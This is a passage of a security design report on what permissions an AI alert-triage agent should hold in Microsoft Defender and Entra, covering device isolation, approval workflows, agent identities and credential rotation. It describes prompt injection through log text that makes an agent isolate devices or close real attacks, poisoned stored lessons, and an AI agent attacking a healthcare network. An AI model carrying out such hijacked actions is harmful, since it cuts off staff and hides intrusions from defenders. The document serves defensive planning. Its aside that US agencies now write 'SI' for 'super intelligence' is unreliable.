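In a hospital, an isolated workstation would lose access to patient records unless the hospital had exempted that connection from isolation. If one computer is offline, a nurse can use another. But if the agent mistook a software update for an attack and isolated every workstation on the ward, staff would have to work from paper and might not see an allergy that a colleague had recorded an hour earlier. The agent would see only devices with similar alerts, unless someone had told it which of them were on a ward.

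### Why release can fail

Red Canary explains that when an analyst clicks "Release from isolation", the release takes effect only when the device next checks in with Microsoft's service, because Defender's software on the device always initiates the connection. If isolation has also cut the device off from that service, the device never receives the release command.

This can happen to a laptop with a full-tunnel VPN, which sends all of its traffic through the firm's network. Red Canary advises having the user disconnect the VPN and, if necessary, restart the laptop. An employee at home can do that with help over the phone, unless the firm has locked the VPN on. Devices that use a web proxy may also fail to recover, and Microsoft recommends selective isolation for them. A firm can avoid much of the VPN problem by letting Defender's traffic bypass the tunnel, but it has to set that up before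 the agent isolates anything.

If the device still doesn't respond, an administrator can download a script that forces the release. The script works only on the device it was made for and expires after three days. Because the device has no network, someone has to copy the script to it, probably on a USB stick, and run it as an administrator. If 5% of the invented firm's devices got stuck after a mass isolation, its staff would have to do this 300 times. Employees at home often don't have administrator rights, so some laptops might have to go to the office. The script's listed requirements cover only certain versions of Windows 10 and Windows 11, so the firm shouldn't rely on it for a domain controller.

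Isolation can also end too early. Microsoft says that a Linux device comes out of isolation when an administrator adds or changes a rule in iptables, the system's firewall. An attacker with administrator rights on the device could presumably do the same.

### How Microsoft limits its own automation

Automatic isolation can still be a good idea. Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which a user opened a malicious file and Defender isolated the computer 128 seconds after the first serious alert. The system took 102 seconds to decide what to do and 26 to carry it out. Microsoft reports no further malicious activity after that, and QNET's analysts didn't have to do anything until the computer was offline. The case shows how little time a person would have had to approve the command, but Microsoft chose it to promote the feature, so it isn't evidence of how often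 isolation goes this well.

Microsoft restricts its own automatic isolation feature much more than it restricts an application with the Machine.Isolate permission. The feature works only on workstations, and Microsoft says it isolates only devices involved in the incident. The isolation expires automatically if nobody acts. The API command has no field for an end time, so if the agent isolates the wrong laptop at 2 a.m., the laptop may stay offline until someone notices.

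Microsoft also says its system isolates a device only after a high-confidence verdict, and that it keeps the precision of those verdicts at 99%. At that precision, the hypothetical firm's agent, which isolates 12 devices a day, would still isolate about 44 devices a year by mistake. The firm could tolerate this if all 44 were laptops that were reconnected within an hour, but one of them could be a domain controller.

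### The attack on Stryker

In March 2026, attackers used Stryker's control over its own devices against the company, an American maker of medical equipment. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) confirms that an attack on 11 March disrupted its Microsoft systems worldwide, and with them its ordering, manufacturing and shipping.

Stryker's updates don't mention Intune, the Microsoft service that companies use to manage computers and phones. On the day of the attack, Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reported, citing an anonymous source, that the attackers appeared to have used Intune to send a remote wipe command to all connected devices. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* relays more detail from BleepingComputer, another news site, whose unnamed source said the attackers took over an Intune administrator's account and used it to create a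 Global Administrator, one of the most powerful accounts in a Microsoft environment. Security Affairs' *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* adds, from the same BleepingComputer report, that they wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 a.m. UTC.

The misuse of Intune is the best-supported part of this account. A week after the attack, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, cited Stryker in an alert urging organisations to protect Intune and similar software. Microsoft and Stryker both contributed to it. The figure of 80,000 and the three-hour window are less certain, because the outlets reporting them all seem to rely on one anonymous source. The attackers claimed over 200,000 devices, but they had good reason to exaggerate.

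Early reports and Stryker itself said the attackers had used no malware, but on 23 March Stryker announced that investigators had found a malicious file, which the attackers had used to run commands and hide their activity. Stryker says the file couldn't spread, so it alone doesn't explain how so many devices lost their data at once.

Stryker took weeks to recover and didn't restore its operations until the first week of April, according to MedTech Dive. MassDevice reports that the company expected a material effect on its first-quarter results but not on its full-year forecast. Stryker also said that some procedures requiring personalised implants had been rescheduled because of shipping delays.

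The attackers had far more power than an isolation credential gives. In TechTarget's *News brief*, researchers at Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware, explain that a wipe like this requires the rights of an Intune administrator or a Global Administrator. Machine.Isolate can't erase anything. In the published accounts, no AI agent took part in the attack. The case is still relevant because the devices carried out a genuine command from the company's own management service, as they would if a thief used the agent's credential to isolate them. Antivirus software looks for malicious programs, so it is unlikely to block such a command.

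If the reported figures are right, the attackers wiped about 440 devices a minute. Defender limits isolation to 1,500 devices an hour, so isolating 80,000 would take more than two days, and a company as large as Stryker would have time to intervene. Isolating all 6,000 endpoints at the invented firm could take as little as four hours.

CISA recommends limiting the actions each Intune role can take and the devices it can act on, and requiring a second administrator to approve a wipe. Microsoft limits the actions an application with the Machine.Isolate permission can take, but probably not the devices it can act on, and the isolation request has no field for a second person's approval.

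## The case for an agent that recommends and does not isolate

The surest way to stop an agent from isolating the wrong device is to withhold permission to isolate any device. An attacker then can't isolate devices by stealing the agent's credentials or planting an instruction in a log. The firm also avoids granting the extra powers and broad reach that come with the Machine.Isolate permission.

Having an analyst send the isolation commands seems to add little work at the invented firm. The agent isolates about 12 devices a day, so an analyst who spends five minutes on each case before sending the command would need about an hour a day. The agent would still read the 2,000 alerts and search the logs, which is the slow part.

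Experience with older systems also supports using an agent that only recommends. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, quotes Microsoft's annual security report, which describes the core failure that red teams (testers who attack systems with permission) have exploited for years as "too much standing access, too loosely enforced". An agent that only recommends has no standing access to isolate endpoints.

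Someone else still has to isolate the device. An analyst can do it in the EDR's console, where the device limits on the analyst's role apply. The analyst can also start a playbook, a series of steps that an engineer wrote in advance. The Microsoft Sentinel Playbook Operator role is for people who run playbooks on incidents manually. The playbook needs a credential that can isolate devices, but the model never handles that credential.

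A firm can undo the protection of a recommend-only role by connecting the agent's verdicts to an automated playbook. Suppose a rule isolates a device whenever someone marks an alert about it as a true positive. The agent could then isolate any device with an open alert by changing one field, even though its role doesn't permit response actions. Anyone who reviews the agent's permissions should also check what the firm's automation does with the agent's verdicts.

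### The permissions of Microsoft's triage agent

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent comes close to this arrangement. Microsoft lists only basic read access, "Alerts (manage)", and two permissions that let the agent read emails and their metadata when it triages phishing reports. None of these covers isolation, so an analyst has to respond to the real threats the agent finds. Microsoft puts response actions under a separate permission, "Response (manage)", which also lets its holder approve remediation that Defender has proposed.

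The "Alerts (manage)" permission also lets its holder start automated investigations, run scans, collect investigation packages (diagnostic data from a device) and manage device tags. The firm chooses which products a role covers, and Microsoft's list for the triage agent leaves out Defender for Endpoint, so the agent probably can't do these things to a laptop. If the firm adds Defender for Endpoint to the role, the agent will probably gain these powers. If the firm also groups its devices by tag, the agent might be able to move a device into a different group by changing its tag.

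The agent triages only emails that users report, more than 50 kinds of cloud alert and three kinds of identity alert. It doesn't cover the encoded command on the laptop in accounts, so the invented firm would need its own agent for that alert, with similar permissions.

### Closing a real attack as a false alarm

Even without a response permission, the agent isn't read-only, because it can close a real alert as a false positive. Unlike a wrong isolation, a wrong closure gives no user a reason to call the help desk. An attacker might try to cause one by naming a malicious script to look like an approved security test. Microsoft's agent can close alerts for an account taken over by an attacker trying common passwords and for the possible disabling of security tools, among others. A wrong verdict on either could leave an intruder undetected for days.

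Some firms already let software close alerts without an analyst. A built-in Microsoft rule resolves alerts about emails that users have reported, and customers have to switch it off before the agent can triage those alerts. For a firm that used the rule, an agent that examines each email may well be an improvement.

The firm can have analysts recheck a sample of the closed alerts. Microsoft's agent tags the incidents it works on, which makes them easy to find. If the invented firm's agent closes 1,800 alerts a day, a random 5% sample is 90 alerts. At five minutes each, rechecking them takes seven and a half hours, about one analyst's working day. If the agent wrongly closes one real attack a day, the sample has a one-in-20 chance of including it. Over 30 days, the chance of finding at least one of the 30 mistakes is about 79%. Sampling is therefore a good way to estimate how often the agent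 is wrong, but it will probably miss any particular attack. Analysts should also reach their own verdict before they read the agent's explanation, or they may simply agree with it.

A rule that bars the agent from closing alerts above a certain severity protects the most serious cases. In AirMDR's *The Lean Security Team Index* (2026), a vendor's survey of small security teams, 65% would trust AI to close low-severity alerts with human oversight. Microsoft's setup guide describes switches for email, cloud and identity alerts, but no severity limit. A firm could write a small program that reopens any high-severity alert the agent closes. The program has to run separately from the agent, with its own credential, so that a hijacked agent can't switch it off.

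Severity is an imperfect guide because the detection system usually assigns it before anyone has investigated. The first sign of a serious attack can be a low-severity alert about a strange login. So the program should also reopen alerts that involve a critical device or a device with another unresolved alert from the same day.

A second check before an alert is closed can catch mistakes sooner. If the check is another language model that reads the same logs, the same planted text may fool both models. A better check uses evidence that would be hard for the attacker to change. For example, if the agent decides that the encoded command in accounts came from a software update, a simple program can look for that update in the firm's deployment records. If the update isn't there, the alert stays open.

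Microsoft's agent can also learn to repeat a mistake. Analysts can correct its verdicts on emails, and the agent can store a correction as a lesson for similar cases. A careless lesson, or one from an attacker who has taken over an analyst's account, could make it wrongly close a whole group of similar phishing reports. An analyst must explicitly choose to teach the agent, and a Security Administrator can reject a lesson later. Someone should review the stored lessons regularly.

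The strictest remedy is to withhold "Alerts (manage)" and have the agent write its verdicts elsewhere, such as in a separate ticket. Analysts would then have to close every alert. At one minute each, 2,000 alerts a day would take over 33 hours of work, and the firm would lose much of the agent's benefit. For most firms, it makes more sense to let the agent close low-severity alerts, with an independent program to reopen the exceptions and regular sampling to measure the agent's mistakes.

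### Whether people respond quickly enough

An analyst may isolate a device too late, especially at night. Security companies often measure an attacker's speed by breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised computer to another one. CrowdStrike (2026) bases its figure on intrusions its own threat hunters and analysts track. ReliaQuest (2026), which sells automated security operations, uses incidents it has investigated. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) draws on 661 cases the company's response teams handled. It instead measures how long attackers take to go after Active Directory, the login system that runs on domain controllers.

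Cyberbit (2026), a training company, timed security teams in more than 1,600 simulated attack exercises. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) gives times from a real attack in September 2026 on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer-run non-profit.

Vendors of autonomous response report much shorter times. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* and *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks* relay two vendors' claims. The table marks such figures as claims because the vendors are describing products they sell.

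| What the figure measures | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Average breakout time in 2025 | 29 minutes; fastest 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| Average breakout time in 2025 | 34 minutes; fastest 4 minutes | ReliaQuest |
| Median time to go after Active Directory | 3.4 hours | Sophos |
| Median time to detect a simulated attack | 62 minutes | Cyberbit |
| Median time from detection to first response in a simulation | 71 minutes | Cyberbit |
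| DIVD's time to first response, and from there to containment | 19 hours, then 9 hours | DIVD, in Columbus |
| Vendor's claim: automated containment | 4 minutes, against up to 16 hours by hand | ReliaQuest |
| Vendor's claim: AI investigation of a critical alert | "Minutes" | SentinelOne, in Help Net Security |
| Vendor's claim: AI containment of an attack on an account | Under 2 minutes on average; fastest 21 seconds | Blackpoint, in Help Net Security |

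By these figures, a typical attacker reaches a second computer before a typical team has detected the attack. Cyberbit sells the kind of exercises it measured, and a simulation may be harder or easier than a real attack. Still, its median times are so much longer than the breakout times that a moderate error wouldn't change the conclusion.

Sophos's 3.4 hours would give analysts more time to protect the domain controllers. But Sophos's cases end in October 2025, when it saw little sign that AI was changing attacks. Columbus reports that CrowdStrike's hunters had already recorded three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first. In one intrusion, at an Argentine healthcare organisation, an AI agent switched to a new method of attacking the domain controller 29 seconds after the network's defences blocked it. Seventeen minutes later, it had extracted five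 password hashes, which an attacker can try to crack or reuse.

Another common figure, 22 seconds, is the median time between one group's break-in and its handover of access to a second group, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). It doesn't measure how fast attackers spread. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that such handovers appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations.

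Attackers also favour the hours when fewer analysts are at work. Sophos found that 88% of ransomware deployments happened outside business hours. The figure makes this preference look stronger than it is, because about 70% of the week falls outside business hours if they run from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays. According to a survey infographic from SANS, a security training organisation, 79% of security operations centres run around the clock. But Semperis, which sells identity security, found that 78% of respondents with such a centre cut its staffing by at least half at weekends and holidays. According to ROI-NJ's *Semperis study* (2025), a report on the same survey, 6% have no staff there at those times.

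None of these sources measures how long a paid team takes to respond at night. DIVD's 28 hours are an extreme case because its volunteers had to assemble in person. Isolation also isn't the only way to slow an attacker down. Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) reports that the attackers gained full control of a server "in seconds", but that DIVD limited the damage partly because it had divided its network into segments.

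### How much delay a person adds

An agent that only recommends can investigate an alert as quickly as one that also isolates devices, but isolation has to wait for an analyst to act on the recommendation. That could take a few minutes if an analyst is on shift, or until morning if nobody is on shift or on call.

The vendors' figures measure investigation, not this delay. SentinelOne says its AI handles more than 8,500 critical investigations a day and that in one weekend it investigated more than 5,000 critical alerts, each within minutes. A firm could investigate as quickly with an agent that has no permission to isolate. When SentinelOne announced the workflows that turn its AI's findings into responses, they weren't yet generally available.

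Blackpoint's times include a response, but they are for Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts, not laptops or servers. ReliaQuest compares its automated containment time with "up to" 16 hours for manual containment, an upper limit that could be far above what a typical team needs. A fair test would give the same finished recommendation to an analyst on shift and to an automated system, and time both.

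### Fixed rules for clear cases

A firm can have devices isolated at night without giving the agent permission to isolate them. An engineer can write a rule that isolates a laptop when the EDR reports a known password-stealing tool, provided the laptop isn't on the critical device list. In ReliaQuest's annual threat report, *Speed Wins When Identity Fails*, Feminella and Keyes (2026) recommend automated playbooks that isolate devices when high-confidence threats appear. Defender's own automatic isolation, as in the QNET case, also requires no permission for the agent.

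A fixed rule compares values and doesn't interpret text, so it can't follow an instruction in a log entry. An attacker could still trigger the rule by running the tool on many laptops. The firm can limit this by letting the rule isolate, say, five devices an hour before it has to call an analyst.

SentinelOne criticises playbooks as fixed decision trees that fail when events don't follow the expected sequence. Feminella and Keyes recommend automated playbooks, but call traditional playbook automation too slow for a four-minute breakout and too rigid to catch an intruder who stays hidden for months. SentinelOne and ReliaQuest both sell AI as the alternative. The criticism that playbooks are slow applies mainly to those that wait for a person, because a computer can apply a simple rule within seconds.

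Rigidity is the more serious problem. Some legitimate administration tools run encoded commands, so a rule that isolated every laptop running one would cut off people who had done nothing wrong. A rule narrow enough to avoid this would probably miss the attack in accounts, so someone still has to judge such cases.

Suppose fixed rules handle eight of the invented firm's 12 daily isolations and analysts decide the other four. If those four are spread evenly through the day and week, about 20 of the week's 28 will come outside business hours. A firm with a night shift can easily manage that, but one that relies on a single analyst on call at home will struggle, and the analyst may start approving requests just to get back to sleep.

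The firm could instead require human approval only for critical devices. These are 150 of its 6,000 endpoints, so if isolations fall evenly across all devices, the analyst would get about two requests a week. But fixed rules would then have to handle every ordinary laptop, including the difficult cases. If the firm leaves the difficult cases to the agent, the agent gains the power to isolate as well as recommend.

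Delay can also do the most harm on critical devices. In the Argentine attack, an analyst who took half an hour to answer the phone would have been too late to protect the five password hashes. But mistakenly isolating these devices is harmful too, so some delay is reasonable, provided someone is always available to make the decision.

### Whether people check what they approve

Human approval helps only if the person would refuse a bad request. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that analysts would. In this survey of 444 security operations practitioners, 79% used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Crowley writes that the rest use AI without systematic validation, and warns of confident, well-formatted output "that no one has the expertise to challenge". This evidence is indirect, because the percentages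 describe how teams organise their use of AI and the warning is Crowley's interpretation. Neither shows how often analysts approve a wrong isolation.

The design of the approval screen can also encourage analysts to approve out of habit. Elastic, for example, has a one-click button for agreeing with the AI, while disagreeing presumably takes more work. A firm that counts those clicks can't easily tell how many came from analysts who had read the evidence.

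An accurate agent may make the problem worse. If 99% of the invented firm's 12 daily recommendations are right, an analyst who approves all of them will be wrong only about once every eight days. After a few weeks, checking may seem like a waste of time to the analyst. An attacker could also have written the rare bad recommendation, with a summary as convincing as the others.

The firm can test its approvers by occasionally inserting a recommendation they should refuse, such as one to isolate a domain controller because of a harmless software update. The test should run on a copy of the approval screen that can't send real commands. The firm can also record how long each decision takes, since an analyst who approves everything within five seconds isn't reading the evidence.

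The approval screen should show the original alert and what the device does, taken directly from the SIEM and the firm's inventory. If it shows only the agent's summary, a hijacked agent controls everything the analyst sees. For a critical device, the firm could also require the analyst to type the device's name and the reason for isolating it. This is slower than clicking a button, but it makes it harder to approve without thinking.

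Even an analyst who approves requests by habit limits how fast an attacker can do damage. At ten seconds per approval, isolating all 150 critical devices would take 25 minutes, compared with less than two minutes through Microsoft's API. An analyst might approve one bad request without reading it, but is much less likely to approve 150 in a row without suspecting a problem.

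## The case for a permanent narrow role under the agent's own identity

A firm with no analyst on shift at 3 a.m. may want its agent to isolate a laptop without waiting for anyone. The simplest way to allow this is a permanent narrow role. The agent has its own identity, one named person is responsible for it, and the role contains only the permissions the job needs. At the invented firm, those are read access to five log tables, permission to manage alerts, and the Machine.Isolate permission.

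With a permanent role, the agent can isolate endpoints without first requesting permission from another service, so it can still act when that service is down. A fixed role is also easy to audit. It fits on one page and stays the same from day to day, so an auditor can compare it with the logs without working out what the agent could do at a particular minute.

Okta, which sells identity management, argues in *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) against giving agents any standing credentials. In its demonstration, an analyst signed in and told an agent to investigate a server, and the agent couldn't get its access token without that sign-in. This suits investigations that a person starts, but the invented firm's agent starts when an alert arrives, and at night there may be no analyst to sign in and authorise it.

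The drawback of a permanent role is that the permission exists all day. If each of the agent's 12 daily isolations takes five seconds, the agent uses Machine.Isolate for one minute a day, and someone who stole the credential could use it during the other 1,439 minutes. This is the main argument for permissions that expire.

### Borrowing an analyst's account

Letting an agent sign in as an analyst makes its actions hard to distinguish from the analyst's. Teams may do it anyway because it is often the quickest way to give the agent the right permissions. If the agent isolates a laptop using the account of an analyst called Maria, the log records the action under her name, and an investigator can't easily tell whether she or the agent sent the command. If an attacker has also stolen her password, the attacker could have sent it too.

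The agent can also reach everything else Maria's account can, such as her email and the firm's HR system. If a promotion gives her new permissions, the agent gets those too. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* quotes Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, who said he "would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles".

When Maria leaves, the firm should disable her account, but that stops the agent. If nobody remembers that the agent depends on her account, alerts may go untriaged until someone notices. The firm could leave the account open to keep the agent running, but Maria may still know how to use it.

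In the Help Net Security interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of the technology company KloudStax says that an agent doing a job for the business should act under its own identity, with permissions for that job. An agent doing a task for one person should also have its own identity, but each request should carry that person's identity too, so that the agent can do only what both are allowed to do. Thakker rules out borrowing a person's login in either case. Triaging every alert in the firm is a job for the business, so by his rule the agent should run under its own identity.

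### Microsoft's two setup choices

The setup wizard for Microsoft's triage agent offers a choice between a new Entra Agent ID, which is an account made specifically for an AI agent, and an existing user account. Microsoft recommends the Agent ID. The user account can be an analyst's or one that an administrator has created just for the agent.

Microsoft warns that a user account in this role isn't compatible with Privileged Identity Management (PIM) or a Temporary Access Pass (TAP), because neither supports long-term background work. PIM lets a user switch on a powerful role for a limited time, and a TAP is a time-limited passcode for signing in. A firm that normally requires PIM for security roles would therefore have to make an exception for the agent and give it the role permanently.

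Microsoft also advises giving the account a distant expiry date and watching its authentication status, because the agent stops working if its authentication expires. However, this means an account with access to security data may stay open for years, so the firm should schedule someone to review the account well before it expires.

Some firms won't have a choice of identity, because Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents* tells customers to assign an existing user account to Security Copilot agents built by other companies. If such an agent needs data from Defender or Sentinel, a Global Administrator has to approve its permissions first. That approval is a good time to question any permission that triage doesn't need.

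Unlike a user account, an Entra Agent ID has no credentials of its own, according to Microsoft. It relies on the credential of its "agent identity blueprint", a template for creating agent identities. Microsoft also says that permissions granted to a blueprint pass to the agents under it. An administrator who adds a permission to a blueprint for one agent may therefore give it to several others.

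Each agent identity can also have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for it, and owners, who manage its technical settings. Microsoft says that owners can change how an agent signs in and can add other owners. Programs can be owners, so the firm should check that neither the agent nor any program it controls is one.

Sources disagree about what happens when an agent's sponsor leaves. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that, without automated workflows, the sponsor's agents silently transfer to someone else. Simform, a software company, writes that the transfer happens only through a workflow. In either case, the firm should set up Microsoft's workflow tasks and test them with a dummy agent. These tasks transfer sponsorship to the departing sponsor's manager and notify the manager and any co-sponsors.

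The table compares the choices for the invented firm, on the assumption that the agent uses a delegated permission with either user account, and an application permission with the Agent ID.

| | Analyst's own account | Separate user account for the agent | Entra Agent ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the logs | The analyst's | The agent's, recorded as a user | The agent's, recorded as an application |
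| Scope | Everything the analyst can do, including after a promotion | What the firm assigns | What the firm assigns, plus what the blueprint passes down |
| Limit on which devices it can isolate | The analyst's device groups | Device groups chosen for the agent | Probably none |
| When the analyst leaves | The agent stops, or the firm keeps a leaver's account open | The agent keeps working | The agent keeps working, but may need a new sponsor |

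An Agent ID is better for attribution, but Microsoft says its logs of requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's main API, don't currently separate agents from other applications. An investigator has to match those logs with Entra's sign-in logs to find out which requests came from an agent.

The separate user account protects critical devices better because it can restrict the agent to the group of 5,850 ordinary ones. The Agent ID is the better choice for an agent that only triages alerts. If the agent also isolates devices, the device limit probably matters more than a tidier log, so the invented firm should use a separate user account for isolation unless a gateway enforces the limit. Entra also supports user accounts that belong to agent identities. These might combine both advantages, but the firm would have to test whether Defender's device groups apply to them.

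### What NIST has proposed

An official standard is still in preparation. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed an NCCoE project on agent identity in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. One of their three possible use cases is an agent that analyses security information and either takes or recommends action. They consider it a higher risk than an office assistant because security data is so sensitive.

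The paper consists largely of questions, including how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, and whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only for one task. Another is how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The invented firm faced this difficulty when it chose its five log tables.

NIST took comments until 2 April and received over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). *Back to the Future*, its first blog post based on them, supports much of the case for a dedicated identity. It calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts" and says each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. It also warns that people who receive too many approval requests start to click "allow" by reflex, which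 is a reason to let an agent handle routine cases alone.

NIST's support doesn't extend to making the role permanent. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out principles that Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises as keeping an agent's access "minimal, temporary and revocable". A permanent narrow role can be minimal and revocable, but it isn't temporary. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully meet every principle, so a firm that departs from one may have little choice for now.

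NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* reports that the centre has published a summary of the comments on the project and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, but has yet to publish a draft project description. (US agencies now write "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".) The final product will be a practice guide with example systems. A firm that deploys an agent before then has to make these choices itself.

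### Separate identities for reading and isolating

Very few of the agent's API calls isolate a device. If one credential covers everything, even a routine log search uses one that can isolate a domain controller. The firm should use two identities, one for reading logs and managing alerts and another for isolating devices.

If both identities are Entra Agent IDs, they need separate blueprints, because anyone who stole a shared blueprint's credential could probably request tokens for either identity.

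Suppose an engineer accidentally copies the reading credential into a shared folder, and a thief finds it. The thief can search five log tables and close alerts but can't isolate anything. A thief who finds only the isolation credential also needs Defender's own ID for each device to isolate it. The ID is a long string that is impractical to guess, and the permission to isolate doesn't include permission to list IDs. The thief would have to get them elsewhere, and the firm's device logs are an obvious place to look. Separating the two credentials therefore somewhat limits what a thief can do with either one alone.

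This protection disappears if the two credentials are on the same server, because anyone who takes over the server can copy both. The firm should run the isolation tool on a separate machine that the agent can call but can't log in to.

Separate identities for triage and isolation offer much less protection against a hijacked agent if one model can still call both tools. Thakker told Help Net Security that short-lived credentials and proxies likewise don't stop a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has. Even so, separate identities let the firm switch off isolation after an incident and leave triage running.

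The invented firm can get more from the split by dividing the work between two agents. In MeriTalk's report, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal recommends giving each agent only the privileges its own task needs. The firm's first agent could read the logs and pass on a device ID, an alert number and a reason from a fixed list. The second would decide whether to isolate the device without reading the attacker's text. The first agent could still name the wrong device, so the second should look up the alert and check that it concerns that device, using only fields an attacker can't write to.

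### Secrets, certificates and federation

Semperis lists three kinds of credential that a blueprint can use to request access tokens: client secrets, certificates and federated identity credentials.

A client secret is a password-like string that the agent sends to Entra whenever it needs a token. It is easy to set up but also easy to copy. NIST notes that people often leave API keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, so an agent that reads logs all day could come across its own secret.

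An agent that uses a certificate signs each token request with a private key. Entra checks the signature with the matching public key, so the private key never crosses the network. A thief can copy a key in an ordinary file as easily as a secret, but if the key is in a security chip that doesn't allow export, the thief can use it only while in control of the server. The agent can't get new tokens once its certificate expires.

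Workload identity federation removes the stored secret. Suppose the agent runs on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of servers. The agent then gets a token as follows:

1. Kubernetes gives the agent a short-lived signed token that identifies the program.
2. The agent sends this token to Entra.
3. Entra checks the signature against the public keys that the Kubernetes system publishes, and checks that the issuer, the program's name and the intended recipient match the values an administrator entered earlier.
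4. If everything matches, Entra returns an access token for the API.

The firm has no long-lived secret to lose or replace. An attacker can still take over the agent's server and request tokens from there, or steal an access token. If an administrator sets up other programs in Kubernetes to run under the agent's name, those programs can get the agent's tokens too.

The invented firm should use federation wherever it can, and otherwise a certificate whose private key is stored in hardware. Neither helps with products that accept only a fixed API key. For those, Thakker says a proxy is the only way to keep the key out of the agent.

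### How to rotate a secret

A firm that still uses secrets should replace them on a schedule. Entra allows an application to have two valid secrets at once, so the firm can do this without stopping the agent:

1. **Inventory.** An engineer lists every secret the application has, when each expires and every place that holds a copy. The list should include backups, test systems and outside companies that connect on the firm's behalf.
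2. **Issue a second secret.** The engineer creates a new one with its own expiry date and puts it straight into a vault, a service that stores secrets and controls who can read them. The old secret still works.
3. **Switch.** The engineer points the agent at the new secret and restarts it, because many programs read a secret only when they start.
4. **Verify.** Entra's sign-in logs record the ID of the secret behind each request. The engineer checks that every request now uses the new one, and has the agent isolate and release a spare laptop. If the old ID still appears, the inventory missed a copy, or someone has stolen one.
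5. **Revoke the first secret.** The engineer deletes it from Entra.
6. **Test that the old one fails.** The engineer uses the old secret to request a new token, and Entra should refuse. The test has to involve a new request, because access tokens that Entra has already issued usually work for 60 to 90 minutes.

Firms are most likely to skip the last two steps because the agent works without them. But if a firm issues a new secret and leaves the old one active, a thief can use either. After a known theft, the firm should revoke the stolen secret immediately, before the other steps, even if this stops the agent.

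Rotation limits how long a thief can use a stolen secret unnoticed. If the firm rotates every 90 days and the theft happens on a random day, the thief has 45 days on average. This is better than a secret that lasts for years, especially against someone quietly reading the logs. But rotation does almost nothing to prevent a mass isolation, which would be over within hours. Against that attack, the firm needs a limit on devices or on the number of isolations.

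### What rotation would have done in the Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, attackers copied data from hundreds of companies that used Drift, a website chat agent. They used stolen tokens that let Drift's owner, Salesloft, connect to customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers searched the copied data for passwords and keys to other services. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens.

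Salesloft later reported that the attackers had access to its GitHub account, where it kept its code, between March and June. They then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. If they copied the tokens weeks before using them, a rotation in between would have made the copies useless, unless the attackers could still get into Drift's systems and copy the new ones.

Once the thefts began, routine rotation would probably have come too late. They lasted about ten days, so a 90-day schedule had roughly a one-in-nine chance of replacing a given customer's token in that time. Programs use a refresh token to get new access tokens, and Thakker calls one stored beside an access token "a long-lived secret by another name". If the attackers held the refresh token too, an access token that expired every hour wouldn't have helped much.

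Other controls worked better. Okta reported that attackers tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Sender-constrained tokens could also have blocked the attackers, as long as the private keys weren't stored with the tokens. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

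Rotation was most useful after the theft. *The impact of the Salesloft Drift breach on Cloudflare and our customers* (Cloudflare, 2025) reports that the company searched the copied support cases, found 104 of its own API tokens, and replaced them all. Cloudflare found no suspicious activity connected with the tokens. A firm can respond like this only if it knows which secrets it has and can replace them quickly, and regular rotation gives its engineers practice at both.

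Drift's customers could have rotated all their own passwords without affecting the tokens that Salesloft held. The invented firm should therefore ask every vendor that connects to its SIEM or EDR which tokens the vendor holds and how to revoke them.

### When the role grows

A permanent role rarely stays as narrow as it started. An engineer adds access to a log table for one investigation, or a permission for a new tool, and the addition stays because leaving it in place breaks nothing. After two years, the role may be almost as broad as an administrator's.

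An agent's permissions can also grow as the product changes. Microsoft expects its triage agent to cover more kinds of alert over time, and the permissions it needs depend on which kinds a firm selects. A firm that tries email triage for a month and then switches it off should remove the two email permissions. Microsoft also says that agents can request access packages (bundles of permissions) for themselves, so a firm should require a person to approve each request.

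Regular access reviews address this objection, and Microsoft's *Manage agent identities* includes them among its tools for governing agents. Every three months, the invented firm's reviewer lists the agent's permissions, including those from its blueprint and access packages. The reviewer then checks the logs and removes any permissions the agent hasn't used in the past 90 days. For a fixed role with a handful of permissions, this might take an hour.

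The sponsor shouldn't do the review alone. A sponsor gets complaints when the agent fails for lack of a permission, but rarely when it has one it doesn't need, so a second reviewer from outside the team should have to agree to keep any unused permission.

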